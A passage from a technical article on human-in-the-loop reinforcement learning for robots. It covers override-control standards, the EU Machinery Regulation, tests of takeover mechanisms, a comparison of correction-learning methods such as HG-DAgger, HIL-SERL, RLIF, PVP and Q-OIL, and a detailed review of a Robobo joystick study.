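Two further provisions concern who controls the robot. The standard calls for a selector that can be locked in each operating mode, according to ANSI, the American standards body. The standard's second part also has a clause on local control, remote control and single point of control, according to the equipment maker IDEC. Under single-point control, while one station controls the robot, no other station can start it. When a helper takes part in training, the policy and the person may exchange control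 many times an hour, so the team has to specify which of them can start a movement at each moment.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will also require some learning machines to remain correctable. The requirement, in section 1.2.1 of Annex III, applies to control systems with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe. The 2023 text, as officially corrected, gives 20 January 2027 as the date of application. The European Union has since amended the regulation, so manufacturers should check both the wording and the date against the consolidated version of 29 May 2026.

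The regulation exempts machines built for research and temporary use in laboratories, so most experiments with a helper fall outside it. A robot that is sold commercially and keeps learning at the customer's site is probably covered. The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition of self-evolving behaviour, so the boundary is unclear. The rules are stricter for safety components with self-evolving behaviour, which need third-party assessment according to the European Parliament's summary. A learned program that blocks dangerous actions could come under that rule if a manufacturer sold it as a safety component.

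### Tests before training

A team can find most faults in an override before learning starts. It helps to replace the policy with a short script that sends known commands, keep the speed low, and use foam for obstacles and for anything the robot holds.

| Test | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Lift the wheels off the floor, or give the arm plenty of room, and move each control in each direction | Reversed or swapped controls |
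| Have the script drive forwards while the helper pulls back | The program adds the two commands together when it should replace one with the other |
| Leave the device alone for ten minutes, then knock the table | Sensor drift or vibration triggers a takeover |
| Take over with the hand deliberately out of position | The robot jumps, or drops what it is holding |
| Take over just after a long action or batch begins | The override has to wait for it to finish |
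| Let go halfway through a correction | The robot keeps following the last command, or the policy resumes too early |
| Move the robot to a new place and hand back control | The policy carries out movements planned for the old place |
| Unplug the device, then cut the network link, while the robot is moving | The watchdog is missing or too slow |
| Steer the robot into each edge of its workspace | The limits apply only to the policy, or only to the gripper |
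| Command the arm to a point below a force gauge | The target runs ahead of the arm and the force builds up |
| Freeze the training program and press the emergency stop | The stop depends on the software it is meant to guard against |
| Compare the saved records with a video of the session | The program stores the wrong action, or credits it to the wrong driver |

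## Turning the helper's corrections into learning

An override changes the robot's later behaviour only if the learning algorithm uses it. Some algorithms train the policy to copy the helper. Others ignore what the helper did and penalise what the robot did just before the override.

A single intervention is enough to compare these methods. A wheeled robot drives towards an open stairwell, choosing a new action at every step. In steps 1 to 5, its own actions, a₁ to a₅, take it to the edge. The helper takes over for steps 6 to 9, using actions h₆ to h₉ to reverse the robot and turn it round, then hands back control. The nine actions begin in states s₁ to s₉. While the helper drives, the policy can still compute the actions it would have taken, p₆ to p₉. The robot never carries out these proposals, but some methods learn from them. The calculations below use a discount factor γ of 0.99.

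### Copying the correction

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, took the most direct approach, which is imitation. Their program stores the four pairs (s₆, h₆) to (s₉, h₉) and discards steps 1 to 5. Training then adjusts the policy to reduce

L = −Σ log π(h | s)

The sum runs over every step that the helper has controlled so far, and π(h | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the helper's action. Training uses no reward and no critic. If the helper reversed at 0.3 m/s in s₆ and the policy would have driven forwards at 0.5 m/s, training moves the policy's output in s₆ towards −0.3 m/s.

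Corrections are better training data than ordinary demonstrations because they come from situations the robot gets into by itself. A policy that copies demonstrations makes small errors, drifts into situations the human never showed it, and makes larger errors there. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) explains that the accumulated error can grow with the square of the episode's length, so an episode twice as long can have four times the error. Training on corrections can reduce this growth so that the error increases only in proportion to the length.

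Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. The policy first learned from 10,000 steps of human driving and then went through five rounds of correction, most of them with 2,000 corrected steps. They compared it with DAgger, an older method in which a weighted coin toss decides at each step whether the car follows the human or the policy. People find it hard to steer a car that obeys them only some of the time, so their corrections may get worse. HG-DAgger leaves the human in full control until they hand it back, and it reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than DAgger. The last round produced fewer corrections because the policy had learned to avoid unsafe situations.

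Imitation has three weaknesses in the stairwell example. The helper may be reacting to something the robot cannot sense, such as a staircase outside its camera's view, so the policy has no observation to link the correction to. The policy also can't become much better than the person it copies. And, as with the late rescue from the tree, the robot learns how to back away from the danger but not how to avoid it, because the four stored pairs don't cover steps 1 to 5.

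Kelly and colleagues rule out their method where the human cannot quickly recognise and react to danger. The same time condition applies to every method in this section.

### Storing the correction as experience

HIL-SERL keeps the task reward and treats the correction as more experience to learn from. The reward comes from a classifier that takes camera images as input and outputs 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. Luo and colleagues use two replay buffers. The demonstration buffer starts with 20 to 30 complete human demonstrations, and the training buffer stores what happens during training. All nine steps of the example go into the training buffer, and the four human steps also go into the demonstration buffer. Half the records in each training batch come from each buffer.

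This arrangement keeps the corrections from being sampled too rarely. Suppose the training buffer holds 10,000 steps and the demonstration buffer holds 1,000. In a single draw, the probability of picking a₅ is ½ × 1/10,000 = 0.00005. The probability of picking h₆, which is in both buffers, is ½ × 1/10,000 + ½ × 1/1,000 = 0.00055, or 11 times as high.

The program then reduces two losses, averaged over the batch:

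critic: [Q(s, a) − (r + γQ̄(s′, a′))]²

policy: −[Q(s, a_π) + αH]

The critic's loss is the square of the error δ from the first section. Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, which makes training more stable. In the policy's loss, a_π is an action the current policy would choose, H measures how varied its choices are, and α sets how much that variety counts.

As in the basic procedure, the helper's reversal gains value only if it leads towards the reward. If the robot reaches its goal on the 20th step after the helper lets go, and the current policy can repeat that, the value of h₉ settles at 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. If the helper reverses into a wall and the robot never gets free, the reversal's value stays near zero. A bad correction therefore does limited damage, and the policy can become better than the helper. But a good correction also has little effect until the reward has spread back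 from the goal to s₆.

Luo and colleagues advise helpers against repeated long interventions that end in success, because these make the critic's estimates too high and training unstable, particularly early on. They found that the policy improved faster when the helper made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

### Penalising the step before the takeover

RLIF, described in the first section, comes partly from the same team as HIL-SERL. Luo and colleagues based it on the observation that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. The program gives a reward of −1 to the robot's last step before the takeover (a₅ in the example) and 0 to every other step, with no task reward. The human steps may also go into the buffer.

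While the policy still makes the same mistakes, the value of a₅ is −1, that of a₄ is −0.99, and that of a₁ is 0.99⁴ × −1 ≈ −0.96. The negative value of a₁ gives the policy an incentive to turn away at step 1, which copying the helper would not. But once the policy has learned to brake in s₅, the critic no longer predicts a takeover after a₁ to a₄, and their values return to zero. The robot may then continue to drive up to the stairs and stop at the edge, unless the helper starts stepping in earlier.

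Luo and colleagues tested RLIF with simulated helpers of varying skill. When a reference critic rated the helper's action clearly above the robot's, the helper stepped in with 95 per cent probability. On a simulated hopping robot, RLIF used a helper that scored only about 15 per cent of the reference score to train a policy that scored 108 per cent. HG-DAgger, limited by the same helper's skill, scored 25 per cent. Much of the difference depended on when the helper stepped in. On a two-legged walking robot, with a helper that scored about 20 per cent, RLIF scored 103 per cent when the helper judged the robot's actions and 19 per cent when the helper stepped in at random. With a real person and a real arm, RLIF learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and the final policy succeeded every time.

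A mathematical bound explains why a poor driver can still be a good helper. Let V* be the value of the best possible policy, V_h the value of the helper's own driving, and V_ref the value of the policy that sets the helper's standard for judging the robot. The amount by which the finished policy falls short of V* is then at most

imitation: (V* − V_h) + e

RLIF: min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_h) + e

Here e is an error term that depends on how far the learned policy departs from the helper's and on how large a mistake the helper tolerates. Suppose the best policy is worth 100, the helper's own driving is worth 60, and the helper judges by a standard worth 90. The shortfall is then at most 40 + e for imitation and 10 + e for RLIF. These are worst cases, so they do not prove that RLIF does better on every task. They also assume that the helper applies the standard consistently.

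Real helpers in the *Q-OIL* study mostly stepped in when the robot had stalled. With helpers like these, RLIF's −1 may land on a step that was no worse than the ones before it. RLIF also has no task reward, so a robot that stays in a corner earns zero, the best possible score, for as long as the helper leaves it there.

### Rating the human's action above the robot's

When the helper takes over in s₆, the choice of h₆ over p₆ is a direct comparison between two actions in the same state. Peng, Mo and colleagues, in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, use both sides of it. Their method, PVP, trains the critic to output +1 for the human's action and −1 for the action the policy proposed:

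human steps: [Q(s, h) − 1]² + [Q(s, p) + 1]²

all steps: [Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′)]²

The second formula is the usual critic update without a reward, and it spreads the values to steps that have no label. Without it, success on a simulated driving task fell from 86 to 22 per cent.

A simpler method would give a reward of 1 for every human step. Peng and colleagues tried this and found that the policy learned nothing useful, however much help it got. Rewards add up, so the four human steps would be worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97 = 3.94, while driving well without help would be worth nothing. The robot could earn more by misbehaving until the person took over. PVP avoids this by setting the value of a human action to 1 instead of adding 1 at each step, so a long takeover is worth no more than a short one.

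The method handles steps 1 to 5 less well. They have no label, so they get their values from the second formula. If h₆ is the best action in s₆, the target for a₅ is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and driving up to the stairs looks almost as good as the rescue. The method treats every step that the helper lets pass as acceptable. Only the resemblance between s₅ and s₆ counts against a₅. The network learns a value of −1 for driving on in s₆, so it will probably also give a low value to driving on in s₅.

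PVP nevertheless did well in tests with real people. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator with heavy traffic, its finished policy reached the destination in 86 per cent of episodes after 40,000 training steps, with a person driving for 37 per cent of those steps. HG-DAgger's policy did so in only 4.5 per cent of episodes, with far more human driving. With both methods the helper prevented most crashes during training, but neither method produced a safe driver. There were 56 crashes while HG-DAgger trained and about 77 with PVP, compared with about 2,760 for a standard reinforcement-learning method that trained for a million steps without help. When the finished policies drove alone, HG-DAgger's crashed about twice per episode and PVP's about 0.9 times.

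How the program sampled its data and whether the policy acted randomly mattered as much as the formulas. On another simulator, CARLA, success fell from 73 to 33 per cent when the program stopped drawing equally from human and robot steps. Some policies kept forgetting how to pull away at the start of an episode, because that manoeuvre takes up only a few steps in the buffer. Success fell to 20 per cent when the policy's actions included randomness. The car then swerved so often that people found it hard to react when it was actually heading off the road, so exploration noise can make the helper less effective.

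Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) applied the method to real robots in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*. Their version, PVP4Real, adds HG-DAgger's imitation loss to the policy's objective, which trains the policy both to choose actions with high values and to stay close to what the human did. A four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot each learned within 15 minutes, without a reward or any earlier training. One task was to drive forwards without hitting anything, including a person who might suddenly step in the way. In simulation, the imitation loss reduced how much help the robot needed.

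### Rewarding the rescue but not the mistake

*Q-OIL* returns to rewarding human steps, adding a small bonus of 0.025 to the task reward. The bonus is meant to make the robot try what the helper tried, without forcing it to copy. Even a small bonus can cause the problem that Peng and colleagues ran into.

Suppose the robot starts 20 steps from its goal, which gives a reward of 1. The direct route is worth 0.99¹⁹ = 0.826. If the robot instead drives to the stairs and the helper brings it back to where it began, it has wasted nine steps. It reaches the goal on step 29, and this detour is worth 0.99²⁸ = 0.755. A correct critic therefore prefers the direct route. With the bonus and only one critic, training goes wrong as follows:

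1. The records of h₆ to h₉ each carry the bonus, so the critic raises its estimates for these four actions.
2. The policy shifts towards them, because they now have the highest values in their states.
3. The target for h₈ includes the critic's estimate for the policy's choice in s₉. That choice is now close to h₉, so the target contains h₉'s bonus as well as h₈'s own. By s₆ the four bonuses have added up to 0.025 × 3.94 = 0.0985.
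4. The robot's last mistake, a₅, has no bonus of its own. But its target is γQ(s₆, a′), which contains everything that has built up in s₆, so its value rises by 0.99 × 0.0985 = 0.0975.
5. Further updates carry the increase back to a₄, a₃, a₂ and a₁. The first mistake gains 0.99⁵ × 0.0985 = 0.0937.

The critic now assigns the detour a value of 0.755 + 0.094 = 0.849, which is higher than the direct route's 0.826. The robot has learned to drive to the stairs to be rescued, and because the detour ends where it began, the robot could keep repeating it.

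Q-OIL prevents this with two critics, whose targets are:

task critic: r + γQ_task(s′, a′)

optimistic critic: r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′)

Here b is the bonus on a human step and 0 on any other. The policy favors actions that the optimistic critic rates highly, but both critics estimate future value with the task critic, which never receives a bonus. The target for a₅ is γQ_task(s₆, a′), which doesn't include the bonus, so the detour stays at 0.755 and the direct route at 0.826. In s₆, the optimistic critic still rates h₆ 0.025 higher than the task critic does, which is enough to make the robot try it.

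The bonus can still lead the policy to choose a worse action in states where the helper took over. When an action is worth about 0.8, each extra step to the goal lowers its value by about 0.008, so with the bonus, the helper's action can score highest even if it is up to three steps slower than the best one. The bonus shrinks as takeovers become rarer and human steps make up a smaller share of the buffer, but it doesn't disappear in a short run because the old human steps stay in the buffer. The network may also generalize the bonus to similar states where nobody intervened.

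In a small grid world, a single critic spread the bonus to every square the learner had visited, and the learner got stuck on the way to the goal. On simulated robot tasks, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-critic version got worse as the bonus grew. The full method also includes an imitation loss like PVP4Real's, but with a tenth of the weight.

### HIL-SERL's results against imitation

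HIL-SERL has the most impressive results on real robots. Luo and colleagues trained one or two robot arms to insert a memory card and a solid-state drive into a computer motherboard, plug in a USB cable and clip it in place, assemble an IKEA shelf, fit a car dashboard panel, and pass an object from one arm to the other. The arms also learned to flip an object in a pan and knock a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Each of these tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, including resets and pauses. Fitting a timing belt onto its pulleys took 6 hours, because the belt is flexible and the task needs two arms. Every trained policy succeeded in all 100 of its test trials.

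The imitation policies succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time on average. For most tasks, these were HG-DAgger policies trained with as many episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar amount of correction. Imitation nearly matched HIL-SERL at clipping the cable (95 per cent) but succeeded in only 29 per cent of trials on the memory card and 2 per cent on the timing belt. The HIL-SERL robots were also faster, averaging 5.4 s per task compared with 9.6 s for the imitation policies. This is to be expected, because discounting favours quick success, whereas an imitating robot also copies the human's hesitations.

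Live corrections were essential for some tasks but not for others. When training used 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30, but no live corrections, success fell to 48 per cent on the memory card task and to zero on the dashboard task, while flipping the object still worked every time. The Jenga robot had no live corrections because a person cannot usefully take control while the whip is swinging.

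### Two comparisons in which HIL-SERL failed

In 2026, two teams tested HIL-SERL against their own methods and found that it performed far worse. In the *Q-OIL* experiments, four people supervised six methods on two simulated pick-and-place tasks, with limits of 8,000 training steps for one task and 12,000 for the other. HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed to learn within those limits. One person then supervised all the runs on a real arm, with up to 10,000 steps for each of three tasks. Q-OIL's success rates there were 10 to 50 per cent higher than those of the methods it was compared with, and it needed almost 30 per cent less human effort. HIL-SERL again failed to learn within the step limit.

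The other comparison comes from *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from HIL-SERL's. The method learns separate value estimates from successful human experience and uses them as a floor for the critic's estimates. When the helper takes over, the method also lowers the values of up to ten of the robot's preceding steps, so all five mistakes in the stairwell example would count against the robot. Finally, it puts a "fence" around the kinds of action that people took. Training pulls the policy back towards a human-like action if it goes outside the fence, but within it the policy can choose whatever the critic rates highest.

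All the methods started from the same 20 demonstrations. The table gives the success rates of the finished policies in 60 trials per task.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 86.7% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Fitting a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 95.0% |
| Picking up and inserting a plug | 5.0% | 0% | 91.7% |
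| Routing two cable branches | 5.0% | 0% | 95.0% |

Here imitation beat HIL-SERL on every task, the reverse of the original result, most likely because of training time. HIL-SERL's original USB task, which also involved picking up a connector and inserting it, took 2.5 hours to train. ReF-HIL reached 90 per cent success on its plug task in about 41 minutes, and on all five tasks within 63. If HIL-SERL trained for about as long in this comparison, it may have been stopped before it had learned much. The Q-OIL comparison also allowed little training. Its 10,000 steps would be less than 17 minutes of movement at ten steps a second, the rate ReF-HIL used. With extra steps on one task, the competing methods began to succeed.

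A short training budget hurts HIL-SERL more than imitation because HIL-SERL's critic needs successes before it can pass their value back step by step, while an imitation policy gets a target from the first correction. Luo and colleagues measured this delay on the cable task by comparing the critic's estimates with the return the robot earned. After about five minutes of training, the average error was 0.14 with their value floor and 0.65 without it, mostly because the critic without the floor greatly undervalued the early steps. That critic was a stripped-down version of their own method, so this is indirect evidence about HIL-SERL.

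Training time may not be the whole explanation. Both teams ran HIL-SERL on their own robots with their own helpers, and its performance depends on details such as the reward classifier, the controller and how the helper intervenes. Teams also tend to tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's, and this applies to the HIL-SERL team's imitation baseline too. The ReF-HIL figures appear to come from one training run per method and task, although bad luck is unlikely to explain five bad results in a row.

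The ranking of the methods also depends on the type of helper. In simulation, *Q-OIL* found that HG-DAgger was competitive when the helper always succeeded at the task, but fell behind as the helper got worse. HIL-SERL did better with randomly timed takeovers than with takeovers triggered by a bad action. A published success rate is therefore a weak guide for a team with different helpers and training time. A team with only an hour of a helper's time should not expect to match HIL-SERL's published results, and would do better to start with a method that lets the corrections directly influence the policy.

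It is less clear how long that influence should last. On the cable task, Luo and colleagues added a constant penalty for departing from the human-like action, weighted equally with the reinforcement-learning objective. After about 70 minutes, the robot succeeded 45 per cent of the time with the penalty and 90 per cent without it, but each version was run only once. In Q-OIL, imitation has a tenth of the weight, and it made learning faster and more consistent on the longer of the two simulated tasks. These results suggest using imitation lightly, to get learning started.

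### What each method assumes about the helper

| Method | What it assumes | What goes wrong if this is false |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The helper's actions are close to the best ones and respond to things the robot can sense | The robot copies hesitation and mistakes, or learns corrections it cannot connect with anything it perceives |
| HIL-SERL | The helper gives short, specific corrections, and there is enough time for the reward to spread back | The critic's estimates become too high, or training ends before the corrections have had much effect |
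| RLIF | The helper steps in soon after a bad action and rarely after a good one | Good actions get the penalty, and bad behaviour that the helper tolerates counts as perfect |
| PVP and PVP4Real | The human's action is always better than the robot's proposal, and any step the helper lets pass is acceptable | The critic learns to prefer worse actions, and a moment's inattention counts as approval |
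| Q-OIL | Corrections are useful things to try, even if they are not the best actions | The robot spends its time exploring unhelpful actions and learns more slowly |
| ReF-HIL | Good actions lie close to what people did, and the robot's last few steps before a takeover were worse than a human-like action | The fence shuts out better actions, and harmless steps before a takeover lose value |

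## A worked case: one helper, one joystick and 21 training runs

The joystick study by Miras and colleagues combines two ideas from the previous section. The program stored the helper's actions as experience and gave the robot a small reward for them. The study is small and dated. The researchers submitted it in December 2021 and published it in January 2023, before RLIF, HIL-SERL or *Q-OIL* appeared. But its procedure is easy to follow, and it has a useful control, because each policy that received help had a copy that went on training alone.

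### The task and the algorithm

The Robobo has eight proximity sensors, five at the front and three at the back. A smartphone mounted on top provides the camera, which points low enough to capture the floor as well as the walls. The six numbers computed from each picture are the shares of green pixels (boxes) and grey pixels (walls), and the average horizontal and vertical position of each colour.

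All training took place in a simulator, in an arena 2 m square. The robot had to come within a few millimetres of a box, which the simulator then removed. The robot started each episode from one of seven fixed positions, and the boxes were always in the same places. Each action lasted 400 ms, so a full episode of 200 steps lasted 80 s.

The learning algorithm was TD3, which trains two critics. A policy looks for actions that its critic rates highly, so it tends to pick the ones the critic has overrated, and the error then spreads back to earlier steps. TD3 reduces this by using the lower of the two estimates. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, used the same algorithm for a simulated car and give the critics' target as

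r + γ min[Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)]

If an action is really worth 50 and the critics estimate 47 and 56, TD3 passes on the 47.

### Training alone, then with help

Miras and colleagues first trained 21 policies without help, each for 35,000 steps, or nearly four hours of simulated driving. After every 1,000 steps, which they call a stage, the program froze the policy and tested it once from each starting position, counting the boxes the robot reached and the steps it took.

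Progress levelled off at around stage 20, with reported averages of 6.7 boxes and 180 steps. The 6.7 is probably a median, since the researchers' graph shows medians. The mean cannot have been above about 6.2, because three of the runs never reached two boxes and a fourth peaked at 5.7.

The helper then took the best stage of each run, watched the robot drive once from each starting position, and labelled the run. A "very good" run reached all seven boxes with no visible fault. A "good" run reached six or seven but had a fault, such as pointless spinning. A "bad" run reached three to five boxes, and a "very bad" run reached fewer than three. Ten runs were very good, seven were good, one was bad and three were very bad. Four of the good runs reached every box but wasted time.

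Each of these 11 policies was copied twice from its best stage. One copy trained with the helper for up to five more stages (5,000 steps). The other trained alone for the same number of steps, with the same modified settings. The best policy from each copy then drove three times from each starting position, for 21 test episodes each.

The helper began with the faults seen during the inspection, watched the tests after each stage, then decided whether to continue. Under the guidelines, the helper was to intervene as little as possible and leave a slightly imperfect route alone if they doubted they could improve it. *Q-OIL* offers some later support for this restraint. Its finished policies often chose different actions from their helpers in the same states, and the policies' choices scored at least as high on a reference estimate. This is probably because a task can have several good solutions,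 such as grasping an object from the left or from the right.

### What the researchers changed for the helper

The joystick had two sticks, one for each wheel. When the helper moved either stick, the helper's command replaced the policy's for both wheels, and a stick left in the middle set its wheel's speed to zero. Pushing only the left stick forwards therefore turned the robot to the right around its stationary right wheel. When the helper released both sticks, the policy took over again at once.

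This is convenient for teaching, but it leaves a safety gap. The helper has no simple way to hold the robot still, because leaving both sticks in the middle also returns control to the policy. This doesn't matter in the walled arena, but the helper would need a separate stop button if the robot were beside a stairwell.

The researchers also turned off exploration, the random noise in the wheel speeds. The noise made it hard to see whether the robot had learned from a correction, and the robot often seemed stubborn, which tired the helper. Miras and colleagues judged that the policies had already been trained enough to do without it. Without exploration, the robot tried something new only when an update happened to change its policy, so finding better actions was largely left to the helper.

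The reward needed changing because the original would have penalised a good rescue. To free the robot from a corner, the helper may have to reverse for a few steps and then turn for a few more before any green comes into view. Each of those steps would earn −0.1, and the critic would need many updates to learn that they lead to a box. The program therefore gave +0.1 for such steps when the helper was driving.

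That created a new problem, because the robot could now earn less for facing a box than for being driven around with no box in sight. If the reward for seeing green equalled its share of the picture, for example, the robot would earn 0.02 for facing a distant box that filled 2 per cent of the picture, but 0.1 for being driven. To correct this, the researchers added 0.1 to every positive reward, whoever was driving.

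| Situation | Original reward | Reward during help |
|---|---|---|
| No green in view, policy driving | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| No green in view, helper driving | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Distant box fills 2% of the picture | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Box reached | 100 | 100.1 |

A bonus for human steps can also teach a robot to get itself rescued, as the stairwell calculation in the previous section showed. TD3's two critics do not prevent this, since both learn from the bonus, unlike the pair in *Q-OIL*. The relative sizes of the rewards in this study do discourage it. Leaving out the rewards for green, a box 20 steps away is worth about 81 by the direct route and about 74 after the nine-step detour to the stairs and back. The robot therefore loses about 7 by arriving late and gains less than 1 from the bonus. But this discourages the detour only if the critic has learned what a box is worth, and the robots in the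 three very bad runs had rarely reached one.

Finally, the researchers cut the replay buffer to the latest 200 steps, so each record was deleted after 80 s of driving. They did this because every human action counts as good under the new reward, including mistakes, and they expected the helper to improve with practice. Without the short buffer, early mistakes would have continued to influence the training. They also increased the training batch from 128 to 200 records, to give each record a fair chance of being used before it was deleted.

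HIL-SERL does the opposite, keeping corrections and training on them more often than on other records. A short buffer discards good corrections as quickly as bad ones, along with the robot's experience of the rest of the arena. It also can't undo what the networks have already learned from a mistake; only later training can do that.

### Results

Across the 11 pairs, the copies with help reached an average of 6.5 boxes, 30 per cent more than the 5 reached by the copies without help. They also needed 12 per cent fewer steps, 153 compared with 174. Help improved seven of the 11 runs, of which five reached more boxes in fewer steps and two only became faster.

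Most of the gain in boxes came from the worst runs. The seven good runs already reached six to seven boxes, so they had little or no room to improve on that measure. Further training without help seems to have achieved almost nothing. The inspection scores imply that the 11 policies began with an average of 4.7 to 5.5 boxes, and the copies trained without help ended at 5.

The table shows what the helper saw before and after.

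| Run | Before help | After help | Stages of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very bad: always drives straight | Good: useless rotations | 5 |
| 2 | Good: stuck at wall, slow rotations | Very good | 1 |
| 3 | Good: useless rotations | Good: slow rotations | 5 |
| 6 | Good: useless rotations | Good: quick, slight bumps into walls | 2 |
| 7 | Good: useless rotations | Very good | 2 |
| 8 | Bad: useless and slow rotations | Very good | 1 |
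| 9 | Very bad: always rotating | Good: useless rotations | 5 |
| 10 | Very bad: always rotating | Bad: stuck at wall | 5 |
| 11 | Good: slow rotations | Very good | 1 |
| 13 | Good: useless rotations | Good: no apparent problem, but 6.9 boxes | 2 |
| 14 | Good: useless rotations, stuck at wall | Very good | 2 |

In run 8, the robot reached 5.7 boxes on average before the helper stepped in, and one stage (1,000 steps, or less than seven minutes of simulated driving) fixed it. In run 10, the robot did little but rotate. After five stages it no longer did so, but it got stuck at a wall and was still bad. The difference may be partly because the policy in run 8 had nearly learned the task and the one in run 10 had hardly begun. That can't fully explain it, because run 9 started with the same fault as run 10 and became good with the same amount of help.

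Every run that became very good did so within two stages, and none of the four runs that used all five stages became very good. The helper stopped once a run looked right, so the long runs were always going to be the difficult ones. Even so, a team that sees little progress after two stages has reason to look for the cause before using more of the helper's time. Across all the runs, the helper supervised 31 stages, or about 3.4 hours of simulated driving. Watching the tests took additional time, and seven episodes of 153 steps last about as long as a training stage.

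Eight runs in the table have a better label after help, but the measurements show improvement in only seven. The labels compare a policy before and after help, and they depend partly on what the helper noticed. The measurements compare the copy that had help with the copy that did not. If both copies improved equally, the label would go up even though the help had made no measurable difference. Some changes also don't affect the label. Run 13 lost its visible fault, but its label did not improve because it fell just short of seven boxes.

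### How far the results support a claim about safety

The copies trained without help make it unlikely that extra training alone explains the result. They do not show that help beats the best training without it, because their settings were chosen to suit a helper. With no exploration and a buffer of 200 steps, a robot has little chance of discovering anything by itself. The original runs partly reduce this concern, because they had exploration on and more than half of the 21 peaked before stage 27, then trained for at least eight more stages without improving. The researchers do not say how many of these were among the 11 that received help.

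The helper was the first author, who had worked on the system and could practise for as long as they liked. The same person inspected the runs, corrected them, decided when to stop and assigned the labels, which could bias the results. The box counts are less open to this bias because a program made them. Miras and colleagues aimed to show what a non-specialist could do, and they acknowledge that relying on a single helper who was involved in the work is a limitation.

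This helper had also shaped what the robot could sense. After several failed attempts, the researchers realised that the helper was responding to things missing from the robot's inputs. They watched the robot's camera view to work out what it could perceive, then added inputs. A different helper might respond to something else that the inputs leave out.

The researchers present the work as a way to promote safety, but they measured how many boxes the robot reached and how quickly. They acknowledge that the faults were not necessarily hazardous. The reward has no penalty for touching a wall, so the robot loses only time when it hits one. In run 6, the robot went from rotating uselessly to bumping slightly into walls, and the label stayed the same. In run 10, the label improved when the robot stopped spinning and began getting stuck at a wall. Both changes would be for the worse if the robot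 were running into a person instead of a wall.

The study also doesn't report how often the helper intervened, so it is unclear whether the robots needed less help as training went on. Because the final tests used the training layout, they provide little evidence of how well the policies would work if someone moved the boxes.

### Two policies on a physical robot

Miras and colleagues tested only two of the finished policies on a real Robobo. These came from run 12, the best of the runs that had needed no help, and run 7, the best of the runs that help had improved. The real arena was slightly larger than the simulated one, at 2.24 m square. Its walls were red because windows and people in the room looked grey to the camera. A person removed each box when the robot reached it and put the boxes back by hand for the next episode, so their positions varied a little.

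The robot reached all seven boxes in almost every episode and occasionally missed one. It reached 1 per cent fewer boxes than in the simulator for run 12 and 3 per cent fewer for run 7. The abstract mentions no significant difference between hardware and simulation, but the results section reports a significant drop for run 7, the policy trained with help. That drop was small, about 0.2 boxes per episode.

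Both policies therefore transferred well to the real robot. The researchers did not test the unaided copy of run 7 on it, so they showed the advantage of help only in simulation. Nobody used the joystick to correct the physical robot while it learned, so the study did not test whether a helper can step in fast enough when a real robot is moving.

### Evidence from other helpers

No one appears to have published a replication of the study or a follow-up with more helpers. In April 2026, the University of Luxembourg's record of the paper by Miras and colleagues listed one citation in Scopus, one in OpenAlex and none in Web of Science. The code and data are public, and the researchers suggest repeating the experiment with many helpers who differ in age, sex and education.

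In the closest experiment with many helpers, an earlier one, Wu and colleagues had 40 people supervise a simulated car as it learned to overtake, using a steering wheel to override it. Some practised on the simulator for 30 minutes beforehand. The average reward during training (higher is better) was −0.21 with practised helpers and −0.48 with unpractised ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and neither was the difference between people with and without a driving licence.

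The result does not support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that their method does not require skilled helpers. The gap between practised and unpractised helpers was more than one and a half times the standard deviation within either group, so the groups may have been too small to confirm a real difference.

Another of their experiments is closer to the Robobo procedure. People helped an already trained car for ten episodes, and the car then went on learning alone for 20 more. In one of the methods they compared, as in the Robobo study, the human's actions affected the policy only through the critic. The average reward with this method fell from 1.03 during the helped episodes to 0.19 afterwards, with wide variation between participants. Wu and colleagues' own method also trains the policy to imitate human actions that the critic rates above the policy's own, and its reward fell only from 1.02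 to 0.92. They attribute the first method's larger drop to its policy staying close to its old behaviour even after the critic's estimates had changed. The Robobo study did not include a test like this, because training ended when the help did.

In new traffic scenarios, cars trained with the critic-only method completed 76.9 per cent of the tests, compared with 84.6 per cent for cars trained without help. If there were 26 tests, as these percentages suggest, the difference is only two tests. Cars trained with Wu and colleagues' own method completed them all. Whether help produces a better policy may therefore depend on how the algorithm uses it, as well as on who provides it.

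Peng and colleagues provide better evidence about training on a real robot. Their wheeled delivery robot learned in a corridor 20 m long and 2.5 m wide, from 2,000 steps with a person at the joystick, or about seven minutes of supervision. They then tested it alone, with 20 trials of each situation. It avoided a person walking nearby in 90 per cent of trials. When someone suddenly appeared in front of it, it stopped every time and set off again once they had gone. A policy that copied the same amount of human driving succeeded in 45 per cent of trials in the first situation and 60 per cent in the second.

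These tests come closer to measuring harm than a count of boxes does, although a trial also counted as a failure if the robot got stuck. The Robobo experiment tried to isolate the effect of the interventions, but these tests do not, because no copy of the robot trained without help. A robot that fails in two out of 20 encounters with a walking person still needs someone watching it.

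## Finding out why the robot still misbehaves after being helped

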